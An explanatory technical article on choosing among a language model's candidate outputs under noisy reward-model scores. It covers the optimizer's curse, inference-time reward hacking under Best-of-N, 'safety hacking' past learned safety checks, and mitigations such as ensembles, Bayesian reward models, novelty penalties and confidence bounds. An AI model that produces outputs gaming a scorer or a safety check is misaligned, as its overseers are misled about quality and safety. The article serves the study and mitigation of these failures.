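# Risk-averse selection among a language model's candidate outputs

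## Why the highest-scoring candidate can be a bad choice

Risk-averse selection means choosing among several outputs that a language model has generated for the same input in a way that gives up some expected quality to reduce the chance or size of a bad outcome. The more common practice is to score every output and keep the one with the highest score. This works well when the scores are accurate, but when they contain errors, the highest of many scores is likely to contain a large error, and the output with that score may be poor.

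### The set-up

For one input, a language model (the base model) generates a candidate set of N outputs, which may be texts or actions. A scorer then gives each candidate a number meant to reflect its quality. In most systems the scorer is a reward model, a second model that should give higher numbers to better responses to the same prompt. As *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes, "better" can mean closer to human preferences or, in mathematics and coding, correct. A selection rule uses the scores to return one candidate or none. The Best-of-N rule always returns the candidate with the highest score.

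The scorer estimates a candidate's true quality. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) give as examples agreement with human preference and success in a proof checker or a suite of unit tests. The system cannot observe true quality when it chooses, but a researcher can measure it afterwards and compute the selection rule's regret, which is the expected true quality of a comparator, such as the best available policy, minus that of what the rule returns. If the comparator averages 0.9 and the rule's choices average 0.6, the regret is 0.3.

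A rule may also abstain, returning no answer or taking no action, for example whenever no candidate passes a learned safety check. The check is itself a scorer and also has false positives. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) uses the term "safety hacking" for an output that passes such a check but violates the real safety requirement. An abstention does not count as safety hacking.

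Systems generate many candidates because a model that usually fails may occasionally succeed. If a single attempt is correct with probability p, then N independent attempts include at least one correct response with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) approximates this as 1 − e^(−Np). With p at 1 percent and N at 100, the probability is 63 percent. Each further candidate takes as much computation to generate as the last but raises the probability by less. In practice, scorers that grade each step of a solution sometimes add tens of percentage points over a single sample, according to *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (2026). But the formula gives only the probability that a correct response is among the candidates, and the selection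 rule may still choose a different one.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts knew about this problem well before language models. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. For example, if three options each have a true value of zero and are estimated with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The expected disappointment is also 0.85, since the chosen option is worth zero. It grows with the number of options, to about 2.0 standard deviations for 30 options and 2.5 for 100.

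The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. When they are one standard deviation of noise apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the analyst picks the best option 73 percent of the time. At three standard deviations, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07. These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixed a simulation error that had made the original paper overstate how quickly the curse weakens. The original gave an expected disappointment of 0.22 at one standard deviation.

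The same arithmetic applies when a language model tries to improve itself by proposing K changes, measuring each and keeping the one that measures best. If the measurements are fresh, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the overstatement as (1 − h²)·σ·κ, where σ is the spread of the measured values, κ is how many standard deviations above the mean the best of K measurements should be, and h² is the share of the measured variation that reflects real differences. If measurement is perfect, h² is 1 and there is no overstatement. Requiring a minimum score does not remove the bias, and it can create one when there is only one candidate. Suppose a change has a true effect of −e, the measurement noise has standard deviation e, and the system accepts the change only if its measured effect is above zero. When the change is accepted, its measured effect overstates its true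 effect by 1.53e on average.

Even when scores are noisy, the highest-scoring candidate can still be the best choice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through the simplest case, in which the score equals true quality plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, V/(V + W) points of true quality, where V is the variance of true quality and W is the variance of the noise. That fraction is below 1, so the winner's true quality falls short of its score on average. But a higher score still means a better candidate on average, because the fraction is above 0, and Best-of-N remains a sensible rule. True quality can fall as the score rises only if the simple case doesn't hold, for example if the noise is larger for some kinds of candidate than for others or the scorer becomes unreliable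 at the extremes.

### One good candidate among a hundred

Suppose a scorer gives unbiased scores to 100 candidates. Ninety-nine of them have true quality 0, and their scores have noise with standard deviation 1. The other candidate has true quality 1, and its score has noise with standard deviation 0.2.

The good candidate's score will lie between 0.6 and 1.4 about 95 percent of the time. Any single bad candidate will probably score below that, but the highest of 99 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5. The chance that the good candidate outscores all 99 bad ones is roughly 3.5 in 100,000. Best-of-N therefore returns a worthless candidate almost every time, with a score of about 2.5. Its regret against a rule that always finds the good candidate is practically 1, the largest possible here. Picking a candidate at random would do better, since it succeeds once in a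 hundred tries.

Fewer candidates would have helped. If each candidate were instead an independent draw with a 1 percent chance of being the good kind, Best-of-N would return a good candidate 1 percent of the time with one draw and 2.5 percent of the time with six, which is its highest rate. With a hundred draws, the rate would fall to about 4 in 100,000, even though the chance that a good candidate is present would rise to 63 percent.

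### Why true quality rises and then falls

When selection raises the score while true quality stalls or falls, the pattern is usually called reward hacking. Yano and colleagues explain it by comparing the best score among the correct responses with the best score among the wrong ones. When N is small, the average scores determine which is higher. Going from one candidate to two improves accuracy exactly when a random correct response outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. When N is large, the upper tails of the score distributions determine which is higher. For normally distributed scores, accuracy first improves and later collapses as N grows if, as with the hundred candidates, the correct responses have the higher mean score and the wrong ones have the larger spread.

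They also estimate where the wrong responses catch up. Write μ₁ and σ₁ for the mean and standard deviation of correct responses' scores, and μ₀ and σ₀ for those of wrong ones. The crossover comes near

N* = exp[ (μ₁ − μ₀)² / (2(σ₀ − σ₁)²) ].

For the example, the formula gives 2.2, while the true optimum is six. It leaves out how rare the good candidates are, and Yano and colleagues offer it only as a rough scale for the best N. It does show that the outcome is sensitive to even a modest excess of spread among the wrong responses, because that excess is in the denominator of an exponent.

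*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking more generally. The definition covers any selection method with a strength setting, such as N, where a stronger setting raises the expected score and also moves the outputs further from what the base model would normally produce. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Reward hacking occurs if, beyond some setting, expected true quality is lower even though the score and the distance keep increasing. The last setting before the decline is the hacking threshold.

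Their Theorem 1 gives two conditions on the selection method under which expected true quality, as N grows, either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. To state them concretely, replace each score with its percentile u among the base model's outputs, from 0 to 1. Best-of-N then selects percentile u with density N·u^(N−1). The first condition is that a larger N shifts probability steadily towards higher percentiles, meaning that for any two values of N, the ratio of the larger one's density to the smaller one's must increase with u. The second is that the derivative of the log density with respect to N, here 1/N + ln u, must be continuous and increasing in u. Best-of-N meets both conditions.

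Khalaf and colleagues title their theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which overstates the result. The theorem says that average true quality changes direction at most once as N grows, and it may not change direction at all. They list four possible shapes: steady improvement, hacking (up, then down), the reverse of hacking, and immediate decline. The theorem as printed is also too broad, because it allows any bounded, non-negative measure of true quality. Suppose the correct answers sit between the 50th and 70th percentiles of the scorer's ranking and again between the 99.8th and the 99.9th. Accuracy under Best-of-N is then 24 percent at N = 2, about 2 percent at N = 17 and 25 percent at N = 700, after which it falls again. The theorem's conclusion does hold if true quality changes direction at most once along the ranking.

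With that restriction the mechanism is easy to see. Let r(u) be the average true quality of responses at percentile u. Integrating by parts the condition that Khalaf and colleagues derive for the hacking threshold shows that the effect of a small increase in N is

∫ r′(u) · u^N · (−ln u) du, taken from 0 to 1.

This is a weighted average, up to a scale factor, of the slope of r. The weight peaks at u = e^(−1/N), which moves up the ranking as N grows, from about the 90th percentile for N = 10 to the 99th for N = 100. True quality improves while most of the weight lies where higher scores go with better responses, and it declines once the weight has moved into a region at the top where they do not. In the independent-draws version of the example, a candidate that scores close to 1 has about an 8 percent chance of being good, and one that scores 2.5 has practically none. So r rises and then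 falls, and the Best-of-N curve does too.

The finding that true reward can fall as selection by a learned scorer becomes stronger goes back to Gao and colleagues. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They selected responses with the small models and measured the quality of those responses with the large one. Under Best-of-N, the true reward followed R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model and α and β depend on the small model. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. They chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested its predictions at N = 60,000. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike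 those in the scorer's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the scorer may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

The same pattern appears without the artificial step of using a reward model in place of human judgment. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with known answers, rose and then fell as N increased, for several base models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same result on GSM8K with several reward models.

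Training the scorer on more data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. They trained the scorer on between 600 and 300,000 preference comparisons. The highest true gain from Best-of-N grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For their smallest scorer, a plain logarithm fits almost equally well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

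Good average accuracy in the scorer gives little protection against a bad choice. Huang and colleagues measure a scorer's error as the average squared gap between score and true quality over the base model's responses, and this average can be small even when the few highest-scoring responses are badly overrated. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme example outside language models, in which a predictive model is accurate, stable and calibrated but its top-ranked treatment provides no benefit.

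A team that monitors only the scores will not notice if the true quality of the selected outputs gets worse. Best-of-N's output outscores a fresh sample from the base model with probability N/(N + 1), or 99 percent at N = 100. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that this probability approaches 1 as N grows, even though regret in true quality can grow too. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that no method does fundamentally better than Best-of-N with a well-tuned N when the aim is to win comparisons rather than maximize average quality. However, the paper also notes that Best-of-N remains vulnerable to reward hacking. Tuning N well also requires some knowledge of true quality.

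### The decisions in order

Building a selection rule involves several decisions, most of which depend on the one before. The builder first estimates risk, because it is impossible to spot a problem in the example's hundred scores without knowing how noisy each one is. The builder can then rank candidates on both quality and risk, after deciding how much expected quality to give up for safety. Because the new ranking will also contain errors, the builder separately chooses how much selection pressure to apply, meaning how many candidates to generate and how strictly to follow the top of the list. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune is a procedure for this last step that searches for the hacking threshold.

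Sometimes no candidate is good enough, so the builder has to decide when the system should abstain. Calibration means using data to set the threshold for abstaining so that the error rate among answered inputs stays below a stated level. This guarantee on the error rate usually assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data. An adversary who chooses the inputs breaks that assumption and can look for cases in which a bad candidate scores well. Testing therefore has to measure true quality on both ordinary and adversarial inputs, with data that was not used for earlier choices, such as setting the threshold.

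## Estimating how far each candidate's score can be trusted

A scorer returns only a number, so the builder has to estimate separately how noisy that number is. "Variance" can mean three things here, and each needs its own estimator.

### Three kinds of variance

Take one candidate. Let Z be what actually happens if the system returns it, and let Y be the rating that a randomly chosen user would give to that outcome. The candidate's true quality q is the average of Y. If the score is s, the scorer's error is s − q. Ratings vary as well, for two reasons:

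Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | Z)] + Var(E[Y | Z]).

The first term is the disagreement among people about the same outcome, and the second is the randomness in the outcome. Both would remain even if the scorer were perfect.

More training data can reduce the scorer's error. Suppose a reward model was trained on few legal questions and gives 0.8 to a contract clause that lawyers would rate 0.5 on average. Training it on more comparisons of contract clauses should bring the score closer to 0.5. But if the people who label the data tend to favour longer clauses regardless of merit, more of their labels will reduce the scorer's uncertainty without correcting its bias towards longer clauses.

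Collecting more ratings does not reduce disagreement among people. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75 percent. If half of all users want a one-line answer and half want a full explanation, another thousand ratings will only measure that split more precisely.

Randomness in outcomes behaves the same way. If an agent restarts a server and the server comes back 95 times in 100, further trials will estimate the 5 percent failure rate more precisely but won't lower it. Information about the particular case, such as which user is asking or what is in the server's error log, can reduce either kind of variance.

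### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that differ in some random part of their training. Every member scores every candidate, and the spread of a candidate's scores estimates the scorer's error on that candidate. The members should agree where the training data determine the score and disagree otherwise.

The members' scores first need a common scale. Most reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, and this training fixes only the differences between scores. Each member's scores for a prompt may therefore be shifted by a different constant. Suppose one member scores two candidates 2 and 1, and a second member scores them 0 and 1.5. A rule that ranks candidates by their lowest score picks the second candidate. If the second member's scores were instead 3 and 4.5, which express the same preference, the rule would pick the first candidate.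 *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with a small training penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Subtracting each member's average score over the candidate set from its scores also removes the constant.

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether ensembles reduce the decline in true reward that Gao and colleagues had measured. They trained five reward models on the same 46,000 prompts, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values of the last layer and the order of the examples. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgment. In one version, they flipped 25 percent of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model then generated 12,500 candidates for each of 1,000 prompts. Generating and scoring the candidates took about 700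 hours of A100 GPU time.

Coste and colleagues selected by the mean of the five scores, by the lowest score, and by the mean minus a multiple of the variance. At the largest N, all three rules gave a true reward about 30 percent higher than single reward models did, and up to about 75 percent higher with flipped labels. These percentages depend on where the reward scale's zero lies, so the shape of the curves is more informative. With flipped labels, true reward still rose and then fell as N grew when selecting by the mean, but it never fell under the two cautious rules. Four reward models did noticeably better than three, and a fifth added little.

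The flipped labels also raised the spread among the ensemble's members from the start. An ensemble's spread therefore partly reflects disagreement in its training labels, but only through the mistakes that noisy labels cause. It does not measure how much people disagree about a particular candidate.

Five scores also give a rough estimate of spread. If the members' errors are independent and normally distributed, the estimated variance has a relative standard error of √(2/(K − 1)) for K members, or 71 percent for five. Among 100 candidates with the same true variance, one or two will by chance have an estimated variance less than a tenth of the true value. A rule that favors low spread will tend to select these candidates, so the optimizer's curse affects estimates of risk as well as quality.

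An ensemble of five models requires five rounds of fine-tuning, and scoring 100 candidates takes 500 scorings. Training takes less compute if the models differ only in a small set of added weights. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier work in which such ensembles matched full ones under Best-of-N, while ensembles that varied only the last layer helped little. Monte Carlo dropout takes even less compute because it needs only one model. The builder scores each candidate several times with random parts of the network switched off and uses the spread of those scores to estimate uncertainty.

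### A Bayesian reward model

A Bayesian reward model estimates the uncertainty of each score from a single training run. Yang and colleagues do this with a Laplace approximation, which treats the trained weights as the centre of a normal distribution.

1. Train a reward model in the usual way, but keep its original weights fixed and learn only small added matrices. This technique is called low-rank adaptation.
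2. Measure how sharply the fit to the training data worsens as the added weights move away from their trained values. This is the curvature of the log posterior.
3. Invert the curvature to get a covariance matrix Σ. Weights that the data pin down tightly get a small variance, and the others get a large one.
4. For each candidate, compute the gradient g of its score with respect to the added weights. The variance of the score is then gᵀΣg.

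A scorer with a single weight illustrates this. Let the score be w·x, where x is the response's length, and suppose that training leaves w at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A response with x = 1 then scores 0.5 ± 0.1, and one with x = 10 scores 5 ± 1. The uncertainty grows as responses move away from familiar lengths. But the method assumes that the score keeps rising linearly with length. If people stop caring about length beyond x = 3, the true value at x = 10 is 1.5, and the reported interval is far too high.

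Yang and colleagues tested the method with a reward model of 70 million parameters and otherwise much the same set-up as Coste and colleagues, again with 12,500 candidates per prompt. With a single ordinary reward model, true reward began to fall at large N. Subtracting a multiple of the estimated standard deviation or variance from each candidate's score gave considerably better results, and applying the method to each member of an ensemble improved on the ensemble alone. They report these results only as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to state. The method adds one curvature calculation after training and one gradient calculation per candidate.

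The combination with an ensemble calculates the variance of the average score as if the members' errors were independent. With five members of equal variance Λ, this gives a variance of 0.2Λ. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the correct figure is 0.6Λ, three times as large. The calculation underestimates the variance most when the members resemble one another.

### Repeated ratings and repeated outcomes

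To measure disagreement among people, the builder has to ask several of them to rate the same candidate. The sample variance of their ratings estimates the disagreement. Dividing that variance by the number of ratings gives the squared standard error of the average, which, unlike the disagreement itself, shrinks as ratings accumulate. Collecting 16 ratings for each of 100 candidates takes 1,600 ratings per input, so collecting that many human ratings is practical only for a sample of inputs.

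A language model can act as the judge at lower cost, but its repeated answers don't measure how much users disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues asked PaLM-2, a Google language model, to compare two responses sixteen times, eight in each order, and took the majority vote. Using both orders cancels any preference for the response that comes first. The share of votes for each response shows how consistent the judge is. If it picked the same response every time, the votes would have no variance, even on a question that splits users in half.

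When the candidates are actions, the builder can run each one several times in a simulator. The mean result estimates the action's quality, and the spread and the worst results estimate its risk. N candidates with M runs each require N × M simulations, and detecting rare failures requires a large M. An action that fails disastrously in 1 percent of runs has an 82 percent chance of showing no failure in 20 runs, and the builder needs about 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. More runs do not correct the simulator's own errors.

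### Caution: penalizing unusual responses

*From Curiosity to Caution* shows how to estimate a scorer's error without a second reward model or any new labels. It adapts the reinforcement learning practice of rewarding an agent for reaching states that a small network predicts poorly, since poor prediction suggests the state is new. The paper's method, caution, reverses the sign of that reward and treats poor prediction as a reason to distrust the score.

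The method uses the reward model's internal features, the numbers in one of its intermediate layers after it processes a prompt and a response. A second, smaller network learns to predict these features from the same text. It trains only on typical responses, which the base model generates for ordinary prompts. For each new candidate, the penalty α is the squared distance between the predicted and actual features. The pessimistic score is the reward model's score minus λα, where λ is the weight on the penalty, and the system returns the candidate with the highest pessimistic score.

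In the experiments, the base model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and the main scorer was a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The predictor was trained on at most 5,000 of Llama's responses to the GSM8K training questions, with no data from the other two benchmarks, MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks). N ran from 1 to 512. Scores and penalties were both on a standardized scale. At selection time, computing the penalty takes about as much compute as computing the score.

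The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, in percent.

| Benchmark | Score alone | Penalty alone | Score and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K the penalty removed most of the decline. Accuracy still fell 1.5 points from its peak in the paper's table, although the paper describes it as rising steadily with N. The paper reports relative gains of 4.2 and 15.5 percent, the second of which compares the combined method's peak with the reward model's accuracy at N = 512. In percentage points, the gain is 3.3 when comparing the two peaks and 9.6 when comparing both methods at N = 512.

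A separate experiment on GSM8K varied the penalty weight λ and also replaced the reward model's features with those of a randomly initialized network. Here λ runs from 0 (score alone) to 1 (penalty alone). The cells have the same format as before.

| λ | Reward-model features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9, then 71.2 | 78.9, then 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 79.5, then 72.5 | 78.7, then 71.3 |
| 0.4 | 80.3, then 76.0 | 78.5, then 72.1 |
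| 0.6 | 81.5, then 80.2 | 78.4, then 73.1 |
| 0.8 | 82.1, then 81.0 | 78.1, then 74.9 |
| 1.0 | 81.3, then 79.8 | 77.0, then 72.9 |

Values of λ between 0.6 and 0.8 work well, and small values have little effect. Because λ = 1 drops the score, λ must be a mixing weight in this experiment, and 0.8 probably means that the penalty counts four times as much as the score. The paper gives the default as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another. The main GSM8K results are close to the row for 0.8 and far from the row for 0.2, so 0.8 is the better starting point for repeating the work. The best λ and the main results come from the same benchmark, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

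Random features lower the peak at every weight, though they raise accuracy at N = 512 by up to 3.7 points. Most of the benefit therefore depends on features that the reward model has learned. Deeper features also helped in a smaller test with 100 problems, where accuracy at the largest N rose from 77 percent with two layers to 84 percent with ten.

Predictors with the reward model's full architecture had about half the prediction error of the simplified ones, but using them for the penalty gave lower selection accuracy at N = 512 (78.4 to 80.2 percent, against 81.3 to 82.2 percent). This is probably because a strong predictor also does well on unusual responses, so its error no longer distinguishes them from typical ones.

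### Why the penalty alone sometimes did better

Selecting by the penalty alone beat the combination on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard. The difference is clear on BIG-Bench Hard. On MATH-500, the confidence intervals for peak accuracy overlap, but the advantage is more convincing at N = 512.

The paper's explanation is that the reward model had become misleading on these harder problems. On BIG-Bench Hard, selecting answers by the score reduced accuracy from 17.3 to 1.7 percent, so high scores went mostly to wrong answers. Giving such a score any positive weight does harm. On GSM8K, the score was still informative, and adding it to the penalty helped.

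Selecting by the penalty alone means choosing the response that looks most like the base model's usual output on grade-school math. The penalty is therefore more a second scorer than an estimate of the reward model's error. It can do well because a model's typical responses are often better than its unusual ones and follow the instructions on format. The case studies support the second reason. In one, the reward model's first choice among 1,000 candidates was a long, wrong solution without the required final line, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. In another, a short, correct and properly formatted solution rose from 976th to first.

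Some of the improvement may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Many BIG-Bench Hard tasks are multiple-choice, so guessing would score well above 1.7 percent. An accuracy that low suggests many of the selected responses gave no answer the grading program could recognize. A simple format check might have removed these with very little computation.

The weakness of the models also limits what the results show. The base model has 3 billion parameters and an accuracy of 12 to 23 percent on two benchmarks, so the selection rule has few good candidates to choose from. With a stronger base model, the best responses might be among the unusual ones, and penalizing unusual responses would then discard them. The experiments with open models cover only reasoning problems with definite answers, so the expectation in the paper that caution will carry over to safety tasks remains untested.

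### The theorem behind caution

The theorem for caution concerns a simplified model in which each response is a list of d features drawn from a normal distribution. True quality is a weighted sum of some of these features, which span a space V. The scorer is exactly right about V, but its score also depends on features outside V that don't affect quality. The predictor trains only on responses inside V. The predictor's error on a new response is then approximately the size of the part outside V, which is what a penalty should measure.

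Let σ be the standard deviation of true quality, τ the standard deviation of the irrelevant part of the score, and M the average of the highest of N standard normal draws. The expected true quality under Best-of-N is then

σM / √(1 + τ²/σ²),

while the best possible is σM. The regret of Best-of-N is a fixed fraction of σM, and M grows roughly as √(2 ln N), so the regret keeps growing. Under caution with a large enough λ, the regret is at most

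λ(D + 2ε),

where D is the average size of the part of a response outside V and ε is the error in the penalty. This bound does not depend on N. For large N, caution therefore beats Best-of-N by a margin that grows with √(ln N).

The theorem does not explain the declines in the experiments. With σ = τ = 1, the true quality of the output that Best-of-N selects rises from 1.09 at N = 10 to 1.77 at N = 100 and keeps rising. As in the normal case that Gao and colleagues worked through, the irrelevant features slow the improvement but never reverse it.

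Two of the assumptions matter in practice. The first is that the predictor trains only on responses the scorer judges correctly. In the experiments, it trained on the base model's responses, some of which the scorer presumably misjudged. If the predictor in the simplified model trained on all responses, it would learn to predict everything, and the penalty would vanish. The second is that the features inside V are uncorrelated with those outside it, which the proof needs but the printed theorem omits. Otherwise, the best responses may also be the unusual ones, and a cautious selector would reject them.

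### When every member makes the same mistake

The main objection to ensembles is that their members can share an error. Each member's error is a sum b + e, where b is common to all members and e is particular to one. The spread among members reflects only e. If five reward models all overrate a long, empty answer by about 2 points and differ from one another by 0.1, the small spread will make a score that is 2 points too high look reliable. Adding more members will not help, because averaging does not remove b.

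Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such errors in real reward models. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The models had nearly identical accuracy on held-out preference data, but two models from different pretraining runs chose different winners from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often and tended to overrate one another's choices.

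They then used reinforcement learning to train language models against ensembles with different pretraining seeds, and they found five habits that every member rewarded:

- An assistant trained for helpfulness wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8 percent of the responses in the preference data were lists.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied passages about twice as long from the source.
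- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- They also left out numbers, which made them less specific and harder to fault.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the borderline between good and bad responses but poorly far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They warn that Monte Carlo dropout may fail in the same way.

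Making the ensemble's members more different helps. On a summarization task with the largest reward models, responses selected by a single reward model beat the base model's ordinary output 85.3 percent of the time. An ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3 percent, and one with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90 percent. However, pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, and the five shared habits still appeared in the ensembles with different pretraining seeds.

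Another reply is that Best-of-N applies less optimization pressure than reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues demonstrated the five habits only under reinforcement learning, and they tested Best-of-N with no more than 64 candidates. Coste and colleagues tested up to 12,500 and saw no decline with the cautious rules. But their design made the shared errors that matter here unlikely, because the model that defined true quality also labelled the training data, and the only label errors were random flips. Human labels can have a consistent bias, such as a preference for length, and every ensemble member will learn it.

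Caution and the Laplace approximation are a third option, since neither needs several models to disagree. Both should catch a response far from anything in their training data, but a merely uncommon type of response is harder to catch. If the base model writes lists 8 percent of the time, a set of 32 candidates has a 93 percent chance of containing at least one. A scorer that overrates lists can then select one for almost every prompt without ever choosing an unusual response. The predictor in caution would have been trained on plenty of lists, so it would probably give them only a small penalty. The published comparisons for caution include several other selection rules but no ensemble, so it is still unknown whether caution or an ensemble works better.

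A judge with different training can reveal errors that the scorer shares with similarly trained models. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their reinforcement-learning results with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with PaLM-2, which was not trained on that data. The PaLM-2 evaluation revealed more reward hacking. A builder who relies on an ensemble, a Laplace approximation or caution should therefore have people, or a model trained on other data, rate a sample of the candidates that the rule selects.

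## Combining quality and risk into one ranking

After estimating each candidate's quality and risk, the builder needs a rule to combine them into one ranking. Let R be a candidate's uncertain quality, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Depending on the estimator, R varies across ensemble members, human raters, or repeated runs of an action. The table lists the usual rules. Each rule selects the candidate with the highest value, and hats mark estimates.

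| Rule | Value of a candidate | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Mean minus standard deviation | μ − λσ | Scores with roughly symmetric errors |
| Mean minus variance | μ − λσ² | Outcomes that are close to normal |
| Worst ensemble member | lowest of the members' scores | A few scorers, any of which may be badly wrong |
| Lower confidence bound | μ̂ − λσ̂, with λ from a probability guarantee | Averages estimated from limited ratings |
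| Entropic value | −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βR)] | Risk that more data cannot remove |
| CVaR | average of R over its worst fraction α | Rare bad outcomes, with many samples |
| Cap on risk | μ, among candidates with risk at most τ | A fixed limit on acceptable risk |

Builders usually choose the measure of risk and its weight ad hoc, according to *Beyond Expectations* (2024), a paper on risk-averse learning. The choice of measure affects whether the weight λ must change with the quality scale. A standard deviation has the same units as quality, so the same λ in μ − λσ gives the same ranking when the scale changes. Moving from a 10-point to a 100-point scale multiplies means by 10 but variances by 100, so a variance penalty needs a λ one tenth as large to give the same ranking.

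### The worst ensemble member

Coste and colleagues point out that averaging an ensemble's scores is not cautious, because one badly wrong member can raise the average. Suppose four reward models score a response 1 and a fifth scores it 6. The average is 2, so this response ranks above one that all five score at 1.5. Ranking by the lowest score reverses the order. The lowest score cannot exceed the response's true quality if at least one member does not overrate it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives the same justification.

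With many candidates, that condition often fails for some of them. If the members' errors are independent and positive half the time, all five members overrate 1 in 32 candidates on average, or about three in a set of 100. The rule's strength is also hard to adjust. With normal errors, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the rule behaves much like μ − 1.16σ. Ten members would raise the figure to 1.54.

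*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the rule during training. Direct preference optimization trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and a response's change in log-probability is its implicit reward. The method trains several models on different parts of the data. It subtracts from each model's reward that model's average reward over responses to the same prompt in the rest of the data, which removes arbitrary shifts between the models. It then takes the minimum across models.

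### How large the penalty must be

In the example from the first section, 99 worthless candidates have scores with noise of standard deviation 1, and the one good candidate has true quality 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.2. If candidates are ranked by μ − λσ, with each score used as μ, the good candidate's value averages 1 − 0.2λ and the best of the others averages about 2.5 − λ. The good candidate's average is higher when λ is above about 1.9.

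At that weight it wins only slightly more than half the time, because the highest of 99 noisy scores varies from one set to the next. It needs a λ of about 2.9 to win 95 percent of the time. With 999 noisy rivals, the highest score averages 3.24, and the break-even λ rises to 2.8. The highest of N normal draws grows roughly as √(2 ln N), so λ must grow at about the same rate. A builder who tunes λ on sets of 16 candidates and then generates 1,000 will use too small a penalty.

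These figures assume the builder knows each candidate's noise exactly. If the builder instead averages five independent scores for each candidate and estimates the noise in that average from their spread, some worthless candidates will look reliable by luck. At λ = 2.9, the good candidate then wins about 40 percent of the time, down from 95 percent.

### From a confidence bound to a standard-deviation penalty

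A lower confidence bound gives a principled value for λ. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, derive it for K candidates that each have n independent ratings on a scale from a to b. (K replaces N here to avoid confusion with n.)

1. For a single candidate, let μ̂ be the average rating and σ̂ the sample standard deviation. The empirical Bernstein inequality guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ′, that μ ≥ μ̂ − σ̂√(2 ln(2/δ′)/n) − 7(b − a) ln(2/δ′)/(3(n − 1)).
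2. Set δ′ = δ/K and apply the inequality to every candidate. The chance that any of the K bounds fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is K × δ/K = δ. This step doesn't require independence between candidates, so the same people can rate all of them.
3. Drop the last term, which is the same for every candidate. The ranking then depends only on μ̂ − λσ̂, with λ = √(2 ln(2K/δ)/n).

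λ is of order √(log(K/δ)/n). Because σ̂/√n is the standard error of the average, the penalty is √(2 ln(2K/δ)) standard errors. For δ = 0.05, that is 4.1 standard errors with 100 candidates and 4.6 with 1,000. Both exceed the 2.9 needed in the example because the bound has to hold for every candidate at once and for any distribution of ratings on the scale.

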